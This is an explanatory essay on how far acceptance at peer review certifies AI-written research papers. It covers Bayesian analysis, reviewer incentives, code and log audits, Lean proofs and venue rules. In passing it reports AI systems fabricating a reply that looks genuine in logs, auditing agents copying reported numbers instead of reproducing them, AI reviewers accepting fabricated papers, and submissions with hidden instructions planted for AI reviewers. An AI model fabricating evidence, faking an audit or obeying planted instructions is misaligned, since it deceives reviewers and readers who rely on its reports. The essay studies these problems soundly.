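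Readers don't always wait for corrections. Smith recalls a journalist friend who wanted to put a controversial *BMJ* paper on the front page of the *Financial Times*. The news editor asked whether the paper had been peer reviewed, implying that if it had, it was good enough to print. Smith had read it carefully and asked for more evidence, but by the time he told his friend that this didn't count as peer review, it was too late to pull the story.

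## What does acceptance tell us about a machine-written paper?

Someone who hears that a conference accepted a machine-written paper usually hasn't seen the paper's code or logs. The acceptance is still evidence that the paper is sound if reviewers reject unsound papers more often than sound ones. How confident a reader should be depends on how much more often they reject unsound papers, and on how likely the paper was to be sound before review.

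### The strength of one acceptance

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of *odds*: the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. If a paper has a 30% chance of being sound, the odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Then

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of sound papers accepted ÷ share of unsound papers accepted)

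The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. When it equals 1, sound and unsound papers are accepted equally often, so acceptance should not change our estimate of how likely a paper is to be sound.

Suppose 30% of submissions are sound, and human reviewers accept 48% of sound papers and 17% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, they accept 144 of the 300 sound papers and 119 of the 700 unsound ones, so an accepted paper has a 55% chance of being sound. They are about 2.8 times as likely to accept a sound paper as an unsound one, a figure called the likelihood ratio. An automated reviewer that accepts 83% of sound papers and 52% of unsound ones has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, and its acceptance raises the chance that a paper is sound from 30% to 41%.

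Lu and colleagues report these rates for a NeurIPS committee and for their automated reviewer. The calculation is only an illustration, because the rates measure agreement with conference decisions and nobody has measured the equivalent rates for soundness.

The starting figure of 30% is also an assumption. Audits have found serious problems in anywhere from one in twenty to three in four AI-written papers, so a figure that is reasonable for one system may be far too high or low for another. The table shows how much the starting figure affects the result.

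| Chance of soundness before review | After human acceptance | After automated acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 15% |
| 30% | 55% | 41% |
| 50% | 74% | 61% |
| 70% | 87% | 79% |

A check before submission can therefore matter more than the review. Intology's staff say they verified all of Zochi's results and code before sending its paper to ACL. If such a check raised the chance of soundness from 30% to 80%, acceptance at the human rates would then raise it to 92%. Most of the reason to trust the paper would come from the company's check, which outsiders can't inspect.

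Acceptance by a venue that takes most submissions isn't strong evidence that a paper is sound unless most of the submissions are sound. The workshop that reviewed Sakana AI's papers accepted 70% of submissions. If 30% of the submissions were sound and the workshop accepted all of those, only 43% of the accepted papers would be sound.

### Errors that reviewers cannot see

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue that the strength of this kind of evidence depends almost entirely on how often false work looks convincing. True work nearly always looks convincing already, so increasing how often it does would add little. This fits the automated reviewer well. Accepting every sound paper would raise its likelihood ratio only from 1.6 to 1.9, while accepting half as many unsound ones would double it to 3.2. The argument doesn't quite fit human reviewers, who seem to turn down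 many good papers.

An average acceptance rate for unsound papers also combines papers whose errors a reader can see with papers whose errors only the code would reveal. Suppose 350 of the 700 unsound papers have visible errors, and reviewers accept 17% of them. The other 350 have errors only in the code, so reviewers of the manuscript treat them like sound papers and accept 48%. They then accept 144 sound papers, about 60 with visible errors and 168 with hidden ones. Acceptance now raises the chance that a paper is sound from 30% to only 39%. About three quarters of the accepted unsound papers have hidden errors, compared with half of the unsound papers submitted.

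Deliberate fabrication can make an acceptance almost uninformative. In a test of wholly fabricated papers cited by Liu and colleagues, AI reviewers accepted up to 82%. If the same reviewers accepted 83% of sound papers, the likelihood ratio would be 1.01, and a paper with a 30% chance of being sound before review would still have about a 30% chance after acceptance. But the 82% is the worst result from a test designed to deceive, and the 83% comes from a different reviewer.

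Improving a paper's writing doesn't make its acceptance more informative. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a theorem from information theory, the *data-processing inequality*. Once a researcher has recorded the measurements, rewriting the text or redrawing the charts can't add to the information in them and may lose some. A revision that makes acceptance more likely may therefore make acceptance less informative. The theorem does not apply to reviewers who use outside information, for example by recognising from experience that a score is implausibly high.

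### Repeated tries

An unsound paper that has a 17% chance of acceptance at one conference can go to another. If every committee decides independently, the chance that at least one of *n* accepts it is

1 − (1 − 0.17)ⁿ

For ten tries, this is 84%. A sound paper is almost certain to be accepted by then, so acceptance somewhere is only weak evidence that a paper is sound.

| Number of tries | Unsound paper accepted at least once | Sound paper accepted at least once | Chance that an accepted paper is sound |
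|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 48% | 55% |
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 46% |
| 5 | 61% | 96% | 40% |
| 10 | 84% | 99.9% | 34% |

The last column again starts from 30%, so ten tries leave a reader with hardly more than they knew before.

Real committees aren't independent. A paper with an obvious mistake will probably fail everywhere, so Kamitani and Shirakawa count the *effective* number of independent submissions instead of the actual number. If ten submissions count as only three independent ones, the 84% falls to 43%. This correction offers little protection against hidden errors, because no committee can see them.

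Conferences face the same problem with human authors. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models authors who know how good their papers are and can resubmit them until a prestigious conference accepts them. If a conference sets its acceptance threshold at exactly the quality it wants, it will end up accepting worse papers, because authors can resubmit until the reviewers happen to be too generous. The gap between the quality it wants and the quality it accepts grows with the conference's prestige, the reviewers' inaccuracy and the authors' patience. In this model, using more than three reviewers per paper rarely helps, but better reviews often help a lot.

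Human authors have a reason to limit their attempts, since a rejection costs them months. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2026) show that this makes the decision to submit informative in itself. An author submits to an elite journal only if

chance of acceptance ≥ cost of submitting ÷ reward for publication

If authors gain five times as much from publication as they lose by submitting, those with less than a 20% chance of acceptance stay away. If they gain ten times as much, the cut-off falls to 10%. Someone testing an AI scientist system may not have a career that depends on any one paper, so they lose little from a failed attempt and their cut-off could be very low. The papers they submit would then have a lower chance of being sound going into review. Bergstrom and Gross also describe a feedback loop in which more submissions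 force editors to overwork good reviewers or recruit worse ones. Reviews become less accurate, which encourages more authors to submit.

Submitting ten different papers leaves each acceptance as informative as before, but it makes the announcement that a system has had "a paper accepted" less informative. Three average submissions to a workshop that accepts 70% would produce at least one acceptance 97% of the time. Sakana AI did say how many papers it had submitted, so readers can make this calculation.

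An AI system makes many of its attempts before submission, so reviewers can't count them. Suppose a useless method produces a convincing result 2% of the time and a good method does so 90% of the time. A success on a single attempt is strong evidence that the method is good, with a likelihood ratio of 45. If the system makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, the useless method succeeds 33% of the time and the ratio falls to at most about 3.

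### When looking careful was expensive

The calculations so far use the same pass rates for machine-written papers as for others. Several researchers argue that reviewers are bound to do worse with machine text. A long, clear paper with complete tables used to take months, so reviewers could treat polish as a rough sign of care. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, calls the traditional paper a "proof of work" and says that AI has broken the link between good writing and good research. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, says that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to filter out some unreliable work before anyone had to review it.

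Economists call this *costly signalling*. Suppose acceptance is worth 10 units of effort to an author. Writing a convincing paper takes a careful researcher 4 units and a careless one 12, because weak results are harder to present well. Only the careful researcher has reason to write one, so a convincing paper is good evidence of care. If an AI tool then cuts the effort by three quarters, to 1 and 3 units, both researchers have reason to write one, and readers can no longer tell from a convincing paper whether its author was careful.

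*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) adds editors and reviewers to this story. In its model, the editor can't see how good a researcher is, only how ambitious each submission looks. Ambitious projects used to be too hard for weaker researchers to imitate. As they become easier to produce, the editor has to demand ever more ambitious papers to tell stronger researchers from weaker ones, and those papers take longer to check. Past a certain point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

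In this model, cheaper research would never reduce verified knowledge if the editor could see quality directly. The problem is therefore that the editor can't see quality, not the number of papers. Achim's result is purely theoretical, and the decline comes partly from assuming that reviewers offer less time when they expect their work to contribute less.

Polished writing was also an unfair sign of quality, and researchers who struggle to write in English benefit when reviewers ignore it. In *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing undermine scientists' critical thinking?*, Bietti and Bangerter (2026) defend the effort of writing as an honest sign of quality, but acknowledge that many non-native English speakers face discrimination because of their writing, however good their research is.

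### How editors and reviewers have responded

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a loss of this signal in 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before formal publication). They built software that estimates from a paper's abstract whether its authors used a language model. They then measured the writing's complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

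More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. They conclude that complex machine-written language often hides weak research and that writing is becoming an unreliable guide to merit.

This supports only part of the argument about lost signals. Kusumegi and colleagues measured merit by publication or reviewers' scores, so their study can't show how either relates to soundness. The most elaborately written AI-assisted papers did badly, which suggests that elaborate prose no longer fooled reviewers. Either the reviewers had learned to distrust such writing or they noticed the weak research behind it.

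The study also can't establish cause and effect, and its software probably missed authors who had heavily edited the AI's text. The language models available at the time were much weaker than today's. It covers researchers who wrote with AI, while an AI scientist system also supplies the experiments.

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and heavily AI-written manuscripts accounted for nearly all of the increase. The new submissions were harder to read, as measured by a standard readability formula.

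The journal's editors rejected most of the manuscripts with a lot of AI text. Carrigan's *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn't help you get them published* quotes the results from Gartenberg and colleagues. When detection software rated a manuscript as more than 30% AI, the editors were nearly 30 percentage points more likely to reject it without review. Only 3.2% of manuscripts rated above 70% AI got an invitation to revise and resubmit, less than a third of the rate for those with little AI text. The editors probably didn't know which manuscripts were AI-written and rejected them because they thought they were worse.

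So human judges catch a lot of bad machine-written work. But the editors rejected papers that looked weak, and neither study checked the accepted papers against their data or code. A paper that looks strong but has a hidden error would count as a success in both studies.

Careful editing may also remove the disadvantage. In an experiment described in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited abstracts, knowing whether a person or an AI had written the original. Reviewers then accepted 77.3% of the AI-written abstracts and 73.6% of the human-written ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers can check very little in an abstract, though, so full papers might fare differently.

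On a publishing platform described in *AiraXiv* (2026), automated reviewers gave AI-generated submissions lower average scores than human-written ones, both among papers that human experts accepted and among those they rejected. However, the AI-generated papers may have been worse, so the reviewers could still have been too generous to them.

Polished prose is now a much weaker sign of care, but it isn't clear that reviewers accept a larger share of unsound papers than before. The problem is more worrying for evidence than for prose. *Science or Slop?* (2026) pairs 390 AI-generated papers with human-written ones on the same problems. It reports that a paper's sections, claims, citations and evidence can each look plausible even when the connections between them are faulty. A reviewer who only checks that these parts are present could therefore miss the problem.

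### Judging papers without their authors

Lu and colleagues suggest that blind peer review may be the "ultimate and fairest test" of an AI scientist system. They compare it to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Blind review keeps reviewers' opinions of AI out of the result. Reviewers also apply standards that the system's developers didn't choose, which makes the test harder to rig than a company's own evaluation.

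The comparison with a Turing test also shows the weakness of peer review as a test. A Turing test judge sees the whole conversation, while a reviewer sees only a report of the experiments. Acceptance shows that a system can write a report that experts find acceptable, an achievement beyond any software a few years earlier, but it doesn't show that the experiments support the report.

Kostakos takes the principle of ignoring the author further, saying that a language model drafted parts of his own article and that readers shouldn't care. He is right that authorship doesn't affect whether a claim follows from the evidence, and someone who has checked the code and data can ignore who wrote the paper. Other readers need a starting estimate of the paper's reliability, and the system's record in past audits is an obvious source. Kostakos also proposes that software rerun the analyses behind every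 paper, so readers wouldn't have to take the evidence on trust.

Starting estimates can be unfair. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that as writing becomes less informative, editors may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. An estimate based on audits of a particular system is easier to defend than one based on a university's name, but it would still count against that system's sound papers.

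Kostakos also argues that acceptance has never really meant that a paper is correct, only that it matters. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives him some support, because few of the disagreements between its committees were about fatal flaws. If he is right, acceptance was always weak evidence of soundness, and machine-written papers have only made this more obvious.

A more sceptical view is that acceptance shows only that a paper resembles other accepted papers. Ma doesn't go that far, but reads the result of Sakana AI's workshop experiment mainly as a sign that checking papers has become the bottleneck. The sceptical view would be correct for a reviewer who judged only resemblance, and *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models one. Its AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with the referee's own answer to a question. It accepts a fixed share of the papers that disagree, whether or not they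 are right.

Suppose an AI referee has the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. A hundred researchers each write a paper on the question without using AI, and 70 of them get it right. The referee accepts all 30 wrong papers because they agree with its answer. If it accepts 40% of the others, 28 correct papers get through. A reader who counts the published papers will side with the AI, 30 to 28, although most of the researchers found the right answer.

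Human reviewers notice some errors, and in the *BMJ* trial those who recommended rejection were more likely to have spotted a flaw in the randomisation. Their acceptance is therefore evidence that a paper has no glaring visible faults, which is more than the "only resemblance" that sceptics allow. When an error can be seen only in the code, though, acceptance shows little more than resemblance to a sound paper.

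### A game between authors and reviewers

The pass rates in Bayes' rule can also change as authors and reviewers respond to one another. In Liu and colleagues' game, described earlier, authors do better with acceptance-oriented work than with exploratory work once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial.

Reviewers face a similar choice. Superficial reading saves time, and Liu and colleagues assume that it saves more when there are many acceptance-oriented papers, because these add to the workload. If *x* is the share of authors doing such work, a reviewer's gain from reading superficially is

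−0.2 + 0.4*x*

This is positive when *x* is above one half. In each role, people gradually switch to whatever is paying better.

The game has two stable outcomes, in which nobody gains by changing alone. In one, all authors do exploratory work and all reviewers read carefully. In the other, all authors aim for acceptance and all reviewers read superficially. In the second outcome, a reviewer who switched to careful reading would spend more time for too little reward, and an author who switched to exploratory work would face reviewers who prefer a different kind of paper.

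Whether a community moves towards careful review depends on where it starts. It does if fewer than a quarter of reviews are superficial and fewer than half of authors aim for acceptance. If both shares are above those thresholds, it moves away from careful review. If only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on whether reviewers or authors adapt faster. Liu and colleagues tried 1,681 starting points, and 532 of them (32%) led to careful review when reviewers and authors adapted at the same rate. When reviewers adapted four times as fast as authors, 642 did (38%).

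The acceptance rate is 65% in both stable outcomes, so an outsider couldn't tell them apart by counting publications. But Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted exploratory paper is worth 1 unit to science and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6. The average submission therefore contributes 0.65 units in the careful community and 0.39 in the superficial one, or 40% less.

Faster writing makes the good outcome harder to sustain. Suppose an author can produce two acceptance-oriented papers in the time one exploratory paper takes. Even if every reviewer is careful, the two papers have a combined expected return of 0.70, compared with 0.45 for the exploratory paper, so careful review is no longer enough to keep authors from switching.

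Recovering from the bad outcome takes a large effort. With the original numbers, a conference that relied only on audits would have to guarantee careful, separately funded assessment for more than 75% of submissions. It could instead reward careful reviewers, and stop once enough people had changed their habits for the new behaviour to sustain itself.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about authors using a related model, though one without a tipping point between two communities. In this model, a rational author stops putting any effort into making claims true when checking is rare enough and superficial polish is rewarded enough. A venue's reputation alone does not prevent this, because the condition depends only on present incentives.

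None of this shows that any real conference is near a tipping point, because Liu and colleagues haven't measured the game's two crucial links: that superficial reviewing shifts rewards towards acceptance-oriented work, and that more of this work makes reviewers less careful. The rate at which NeurIPS committees disagreed stayed steady as the conference grew, which is mild evidence against a strong version of the second link, although committees can agree without reading carefully.

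The scientific loss is also an assumption. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 units instead of 0.6, people would behave the same way, but the community with superficial reviews would contribute more to science. The vicious circle broke when Liu and colleagues removed the link between authors' choices and reviewers' effort, as might happen if claims became easy enough to check. Both communities they tested ended up with careful review, including one that started with 80% of its reviews superficial.

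## What would certify a machine-written paper better than reading it?

If the worst errors in a machine-written paper are in its code and logs, the obvious remedy is to check them. Luo and colleagues tested how much this helps by having a language model audit research projects by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist, sometimes with only the paper and sometimes with the code and logs as well.

### An auditor with and without the artifacts

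The audit covered four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, data leakage, reporting misleading measures, and post-hoc selection. For each flaw, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model from 2025. It received a description of the task, rules for spotting that flaw, and either the paper alone or the paper with its code and logs. It answered yes or no. The table shows the results from the 2025 version of the study.

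| Flaw | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with artifacts | Flaws caught, paper alone | Flaws caught, with artifacts | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
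| All | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47.0% | 78.3% | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance with the paper alone, and was right about three times in four when it also had the logs and code. Luo and colleagues explain that logs expose post-hoc selection because an auditor can compare the reported result with all the runs the system discarded, and that code exposes data leakage because it shows where the test data goes. This explanation is sensible, but the auditor always received the logs and code together, so the experiment didn't measure what each contributed.

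Auditors who saw only the paper performed near chance partly because of the study's design. Leakage and misleading measures were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper, so an auditor who saw only the paper may have had nothing to find. This is a fair imitation of leakage that leaves no trace in the text, but real leakage sometimes leaves one, such as a suspiciously high score.

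The auditor with artifacts passed 70% of the projects without a given flaw and 21.7% of those with it, a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. By Bayes' rule, a pass from this auditor would raise the chance that a project is free of the flaw from 30% to 58%. A pass based on the paper alone would raise it to 31%.

That is a big improvement, but it's a long way from a certificate. The auditor also knew which flaw to look for, and still raised many false alarms. If a conference ran all four checks on a paper with none of these flaws, and the false alarms were independent, the chance of passing them all would be

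0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73 = 0.23

Someone would have to look into complaints about most of the good papers.

Newer models should do better than this one when they can see the code. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several singled out AI reviewers for going through the code. One AI reviewer noticed that a program might not detect a certain genetic signal the way the paper described. These are individual comments rather than a detection rate, but they concern mismatches between code and paper, which reviewers who see only the manuscript can't find.

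### An audit before publication

Dong, Zhang and Zheng describe an audit of this kind in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. The conference, STAI-X 2026, audited 36 accepted papers and required authors to resolve any problems before their papers could appear in its proceedings. Dong and colleagues don't present the papers as AI-written, and each paper had authors who could answer questions.

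The authors began by filling in a checklist with one row for each results table and figure. In each row, they gave the script that produces the result, the command to run, the expected output and running time, and how much the numbers might vary. They also stated whether an outsider could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all.

An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each result. It found the relevant code, compared it with the paper, ran what it could and compared the output with the reported numbers. A separate agent reviewed this evidence and decided whether the authors needed to do anything. People compared the regenerated figures with the originals and approved every request before it went to the authors.

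The 36 papers contained 133 tables and figures. The agents got code to produce output for 48 of them and failed for the other 85. Most of the failures did not point to a fault in the paper, and only 17 led to a request. Three of the 48 successful runs also led to requests, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. The 20 requests concerned ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, and nine of those concerned a single paper.

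All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their manuscripts. The agents checked the changes and recommended closing 15 of the 20 issues. Human reviewers closed two more without asking the authors anything further, in one case because the calculation that an agent had reported missing was elsewhere in the code. The last three needed more explanation from the authors, and the conference eventually closed all 20.

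An issue can be closed without the result being reproduced. The agents recommended closing six of the issues because the missing code had arrived, although they still couldn't reproduce the results in full. Fully reproducing 68 of the 133 results would have taken more time or computing power than the conference could spare.

In the first round, the agents spent 6.34 hours running commands, or about 11 minutes per paper. Reassessing a paper took a median of 22 minutes. Dong and colleagues don't report how many hours people spent approving requests, comparing figures and writing to authors, though they suggest that future audits should measure this. Those hours may matter most to a conference with 20,000 submissions.

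The audits were also somewhat inconsistent. Dong and colleagues repeated the first round three times on the ten papers with issues, which contained 39 results. The agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 of the results for the authors to act on. When the researchers replaced the checklists with blank forms, the numbers rose to 28, 29 and 27.

Some of that difference is legitimate, because authors can have good reasons for not releasing everything. But a checklist can also cause an auditor to miss an error. One team wrote a checklist with instructions to assemble a table from saved results, and all three agents that read it did so. An agent with a blank checklist traced the same numbers back to the code that generated the data, and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper. An AI scientist system would presumably write its own checklist, which could unintentionally steer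 an auditor away from the system's mistakes.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger effort, in which 1,221 volunteers with coding agents examined 2,226 papers accepted at ICML 2026 in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible. In 23%, at least one claim was false or contested. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so one failed reproduction isn't enough to condemn a paper.

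### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger kind of certificate. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n³ arithmetic operations, and decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's system proved that for very large grids it can be lowered to 2.25, but no further. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. The November paper added the proof that 2.25 is the limit, along with a formal version of the result for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

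To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results according to fixed rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step fails. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of the proof's length or author. Lean also reports any placeholder left for a missing step. Someone who doesn't understand the proof can run the check on their own computer.

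People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the one in the paper, because Lean checks only the formal one. For matrix multiplication, the formal version must define what counts as a method and how to count its operations. Fast methods depend on subtraction. If the definition accidentally left subtraction out, Lean would accept a valid proof that no method beats n³, even though that is true only of methods that don't subtract.

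Checking a theorem and its definitions can be subtle, but they are usually far shorter than the proof. POPL, a conference on programming languages, also distinguishes machine-checked proofs from written ones. Its 2024 rules let authors submit machine-checked proofs for evaluation alongside their software, but not ordinary written proofs, because the evaluators lack the time and expertise to review those carefully.

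A formal proof also covers only the theorem. If a paper went on to claim that the new method would make today's software faster, Lean could not check that claim. The theorem concerns very large grids, and the method might be slower on any grid that people use, so someone would have to measure its speed on those grids.

### Why experiments have no equivalent

Unlike a proof, which contains all the evidence for its theorem, an experimental paper describes events that happened elsewhere. Logic cannot establish from the text that those events took place.

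Suppose a paper reports an average score of 84.2% over five runs. Software can check the average, but it can't determine from the scores whether they came from the dataset named in the paper, whether the test cases were new to the model, or whether the system made another 40 runs and left them out.

Rerunning the code is the closest thing to checking a proof, because it repeats the computation that the paper reports. It works best when anyone can test the result, as with a program that finds cheaper routes for data. If the program works, it hardly matters how its author came up with it. A claim that one component *caused* an improvement is harder to certify this way, because it also depends on which comparisons the author made. Nobody can rerun a laboratory experiment or a survey from files alone.

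### Missing data and costly runs

Even for work done entirely on a computer, the folder may be incomplete or the experiment too expensive to repeat. Almost half of the AutoSOTA repositories lacked something ReAgent needed for its audit, and *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's guide for the volunteers' agents, warns that many AI papers come without code. Privacy rules can also prevent an auditor from seeing medical or personal data. Dong and colleagues report that at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems, an auditing agent sometimes read the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training, which was impractical.

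Missing material can also corrupt the audit. Dong and colleagues cite a test on social science papers in which agents given the paper sometimes copied its numbers when they could not reproduce them. An audit that copied results this way would certify a fabricated table. A venue could avoid this by withholding the reported results until the agent has finished its own runs.

Better-packaged code makes attempts to reproduce a paper more reliable. *ReproBridge* (2026) tested this by having agents attempt 409 reproduction tasks from eight papers, once with the original code and once with a cleaned-up version. Two people checked the outcomes and judged 33 of the attempts with the original code invalid, but only six of those with the cleaned-up version. An AI scientist system could prepare its files this way with little effort, whereas a researcher may need days to tidy up an old project.

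### Records that can be wrong

Artifacts are better evidence than a manuscript, but they can contain errors too. When Meng and colleagues audited AutoResearchClaw, they found that its copy of a scoring program included a change that the standard version lacked, so the two programs gave the same solution different scores. An auditor who used only the files in the project folder would have reproduced the paper's number and missed the discrepancy. On another task, scores varied by 2% to 3% between runs because the scoring used unseeded random choices, so a small mismatch there didn't mean the reported score was false.

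A more basic problem with logs is that the system under audit usually writes them. The fake reply Qwen produced in Yang and colleagues' tests would have looked genuine in a log. Luo and colleagues altered logs to match the leakage they had inserted, and anyone who can edit the folder can do the same.

Language models are not good at noticing such changes. In *Hearsay* (2026), researchers altered some of the records that an agent's software had kept of the agent's work and asked models to say which ones. One model caught only about half of the alterations, whatever their size. Another caught 97% of the smallest ones, but it also flagged 83% of the comparable records that nobody had touched, so its high catch rate mostly reflected a tendency to flag records whether or not they had been altered.

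A log is more trustworthy if something outside the AI scientist system writes it. For example, a cloud computing service could record when each run started, which files it read and what it produced. This would make it much harder to report an experiment that never ran, though it would not prevent bad experiments.

### Auditors with the author's blind spots

An auditor built on the same language model as the author may overlook the same mistakes. Suppose a model makes 100 errors across a set of projects, then finds and corrects 80 of them when it checks its work. An auditor that uses the same model will probably miss most of the remaining 20, because they are the kind of error this model misses. A different model that independently catches 80% of errors would find 16 of those 20.

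Agents4Science shows how easily this overlap arises. Bianchi and colleagues report that 62.5% of the accepted papers used OpenAI's models, a third used Gemini and a third used Claude. The three automated reviewers came from the same three model families. The conference also used Claude Code to audit the code, so Claude could have been author, reviewer and auditor of the same paper.

Using several models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), models from two families read each of 81 defective pieces of scientific code sixteen times in total. Seven defects were missed in every reading in one version of the test, and 19 in another that differed only in how it described the task. Human raters thought that for most of these, the description didn't settle what the correct code should do. A third family of models helped catch more defects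 but also tended to flag more correct code.

Auditors also have gaps in their knowledge. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on one submission rated it high risk, partly because the code called for models named GPT-5 and o3, which the auditor said did not exist. Both existed, and GPT-5 was one of the conference's three reviewers. The auditor, Claude Code, had presumably been trained on data from before their release. The same report correctly pointed out that the folder contained no experimental results, only a link to another website. An editor who saw only the rating could not have known which of the reasons behind it were valid.

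### Sound code and weak research

An exact rerun of a badly designed experiment repeats its flaws along with its results. Anyone who reran the experiment in the workshop paper on compositional regularisation would again get a score of about 84%, because the same function would put training examples in the test set. An auditor has to read the code with the paper's claim in mind to see that the score doesn't support that claim.

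Sometimes the code and the paper agree and the research is still weak. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on another submission found that the code did what its authors claimed, but criticised the research design, a case study of a single example. (The date on this report is a year before the conference took place, which is probably another of the auditor's mistakes.)

A correct result can also come with a wrong explanation. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents tried to rediscover a known way of identifying particles, using simulated physics data. In eight of 28 attempts, an agent got a result that looked right, but its reasoning failed when the conditions changed. A rerun under the original conditions would have confirmed all eight, so someone had to think of different conditions to try in order to find the fault.

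An expert who has already worked on the same question is well placed to think of such tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) applies this idea in "shadow evaluations", in which an agent tackles the main question of a strong unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the attempt. In two case studies, the agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. For example, they misjudged what would be worth publishing and were slow to abandon dead ends.

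The graders in a shadow evaluation know much more about the problem than an ordinary reviewer does. But the method tests an AI scientist system and can't certify a particular discovery, because a truly new result has no earlier author who could grade it.

### Rules about who wrote the paper

Most new rules about AI at conferences and journals concern authorship. The NeurIPS 2026 position-paper track, which publishes arguments about the field, is a strict example. NeurIPS (2026) required people to write their papers themselves. Authors could use AI in their research, but could use it in the text only for copy-editing and similar changes.

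The track's chairs enforced this with Pangram, a program that divides a paper into passages and estimates whether AI wrote each one. They rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. In 77 of these, Pangram flagged at least 90% of passages. The other 101 had lower scores but further evidence against them, such as a declaration that the authors had not used AI.

Another 123 submissions (12.7%) scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could appeal by supplying the paper's version history. They had to identify a draft from before the AI's edits, the version just after its largest edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs expect this kind of audit trail to become normal.

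The detector seems reasonably careful. It flagged less than half of the text in each of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed. It also misses some machine-written text at the strictest threshold. When the chairs had ChatGPT write ten papers to test it, only seven reached that threshold.

The chairs cared who wrote the text because when a paper is plainly machine-written, reviewers can't know whether its authors checked every line, so the reviewers have to do the checking. Authorship therefore becomes a very rough substitute for verification. The rule would let a fabricated result through to review if a person wrote it up in their own words, and would keep out a sound experiment that a machine described accurately.

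The ICLR main conference's ban on purely AI-written papers is also a rule about authorship. Bianchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that journals and conferences did not allow AI systems as co-authors. Excluding AI from the author list ensures that a person is responsible for the paper. This gives authors a reason to check it, but even perfect enforcement doesn't show whether they did.

Agents4Science welcomed AI authors but required disclosure. Authors had to complete a checklist on methods and ethics, adapted from the NeurIPS checklist, and another on how much of each stage of the work AI had done. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt something like the second checklist. It would help readers estimate how reliable a paper is, especially if audits of particular AI systems become common, but it relies on authors' honesty.

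### Checks on whether the paper is true

Some venues look at the evidence. Agents4Science checked references and scanned submissions for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers. It found such instructions in two submissions and accepted neither. Its *Paper Submissions* page lists the result of each code audit next to the paper's reviews, where readers can weigh it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts to produce an AI-written paper, of which only one succeeded, and that paper passed this audit. ACL also checked content, though narrowly, when it rejected papers with nonexistent references in 2026.

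Other parts of computer science have checked artifacts for years, usually after acceptance, and authors can decline. USENIX does this for OSDI '26, a conference on operating systems, and encourages authors to take part once their papers are conditionally accepted. ACM CAIS's *Artifact Evaluation* rules for its 2026 conference on AI agents are similar. Baek and Pradel (2026) explain in *Artisan* that checking artifacts by hand takes so much work that venues do it only once, and only for some papers. An optional check helps authors show that their work is reliable, but those who have something to hide or never checked their own work can skip it.

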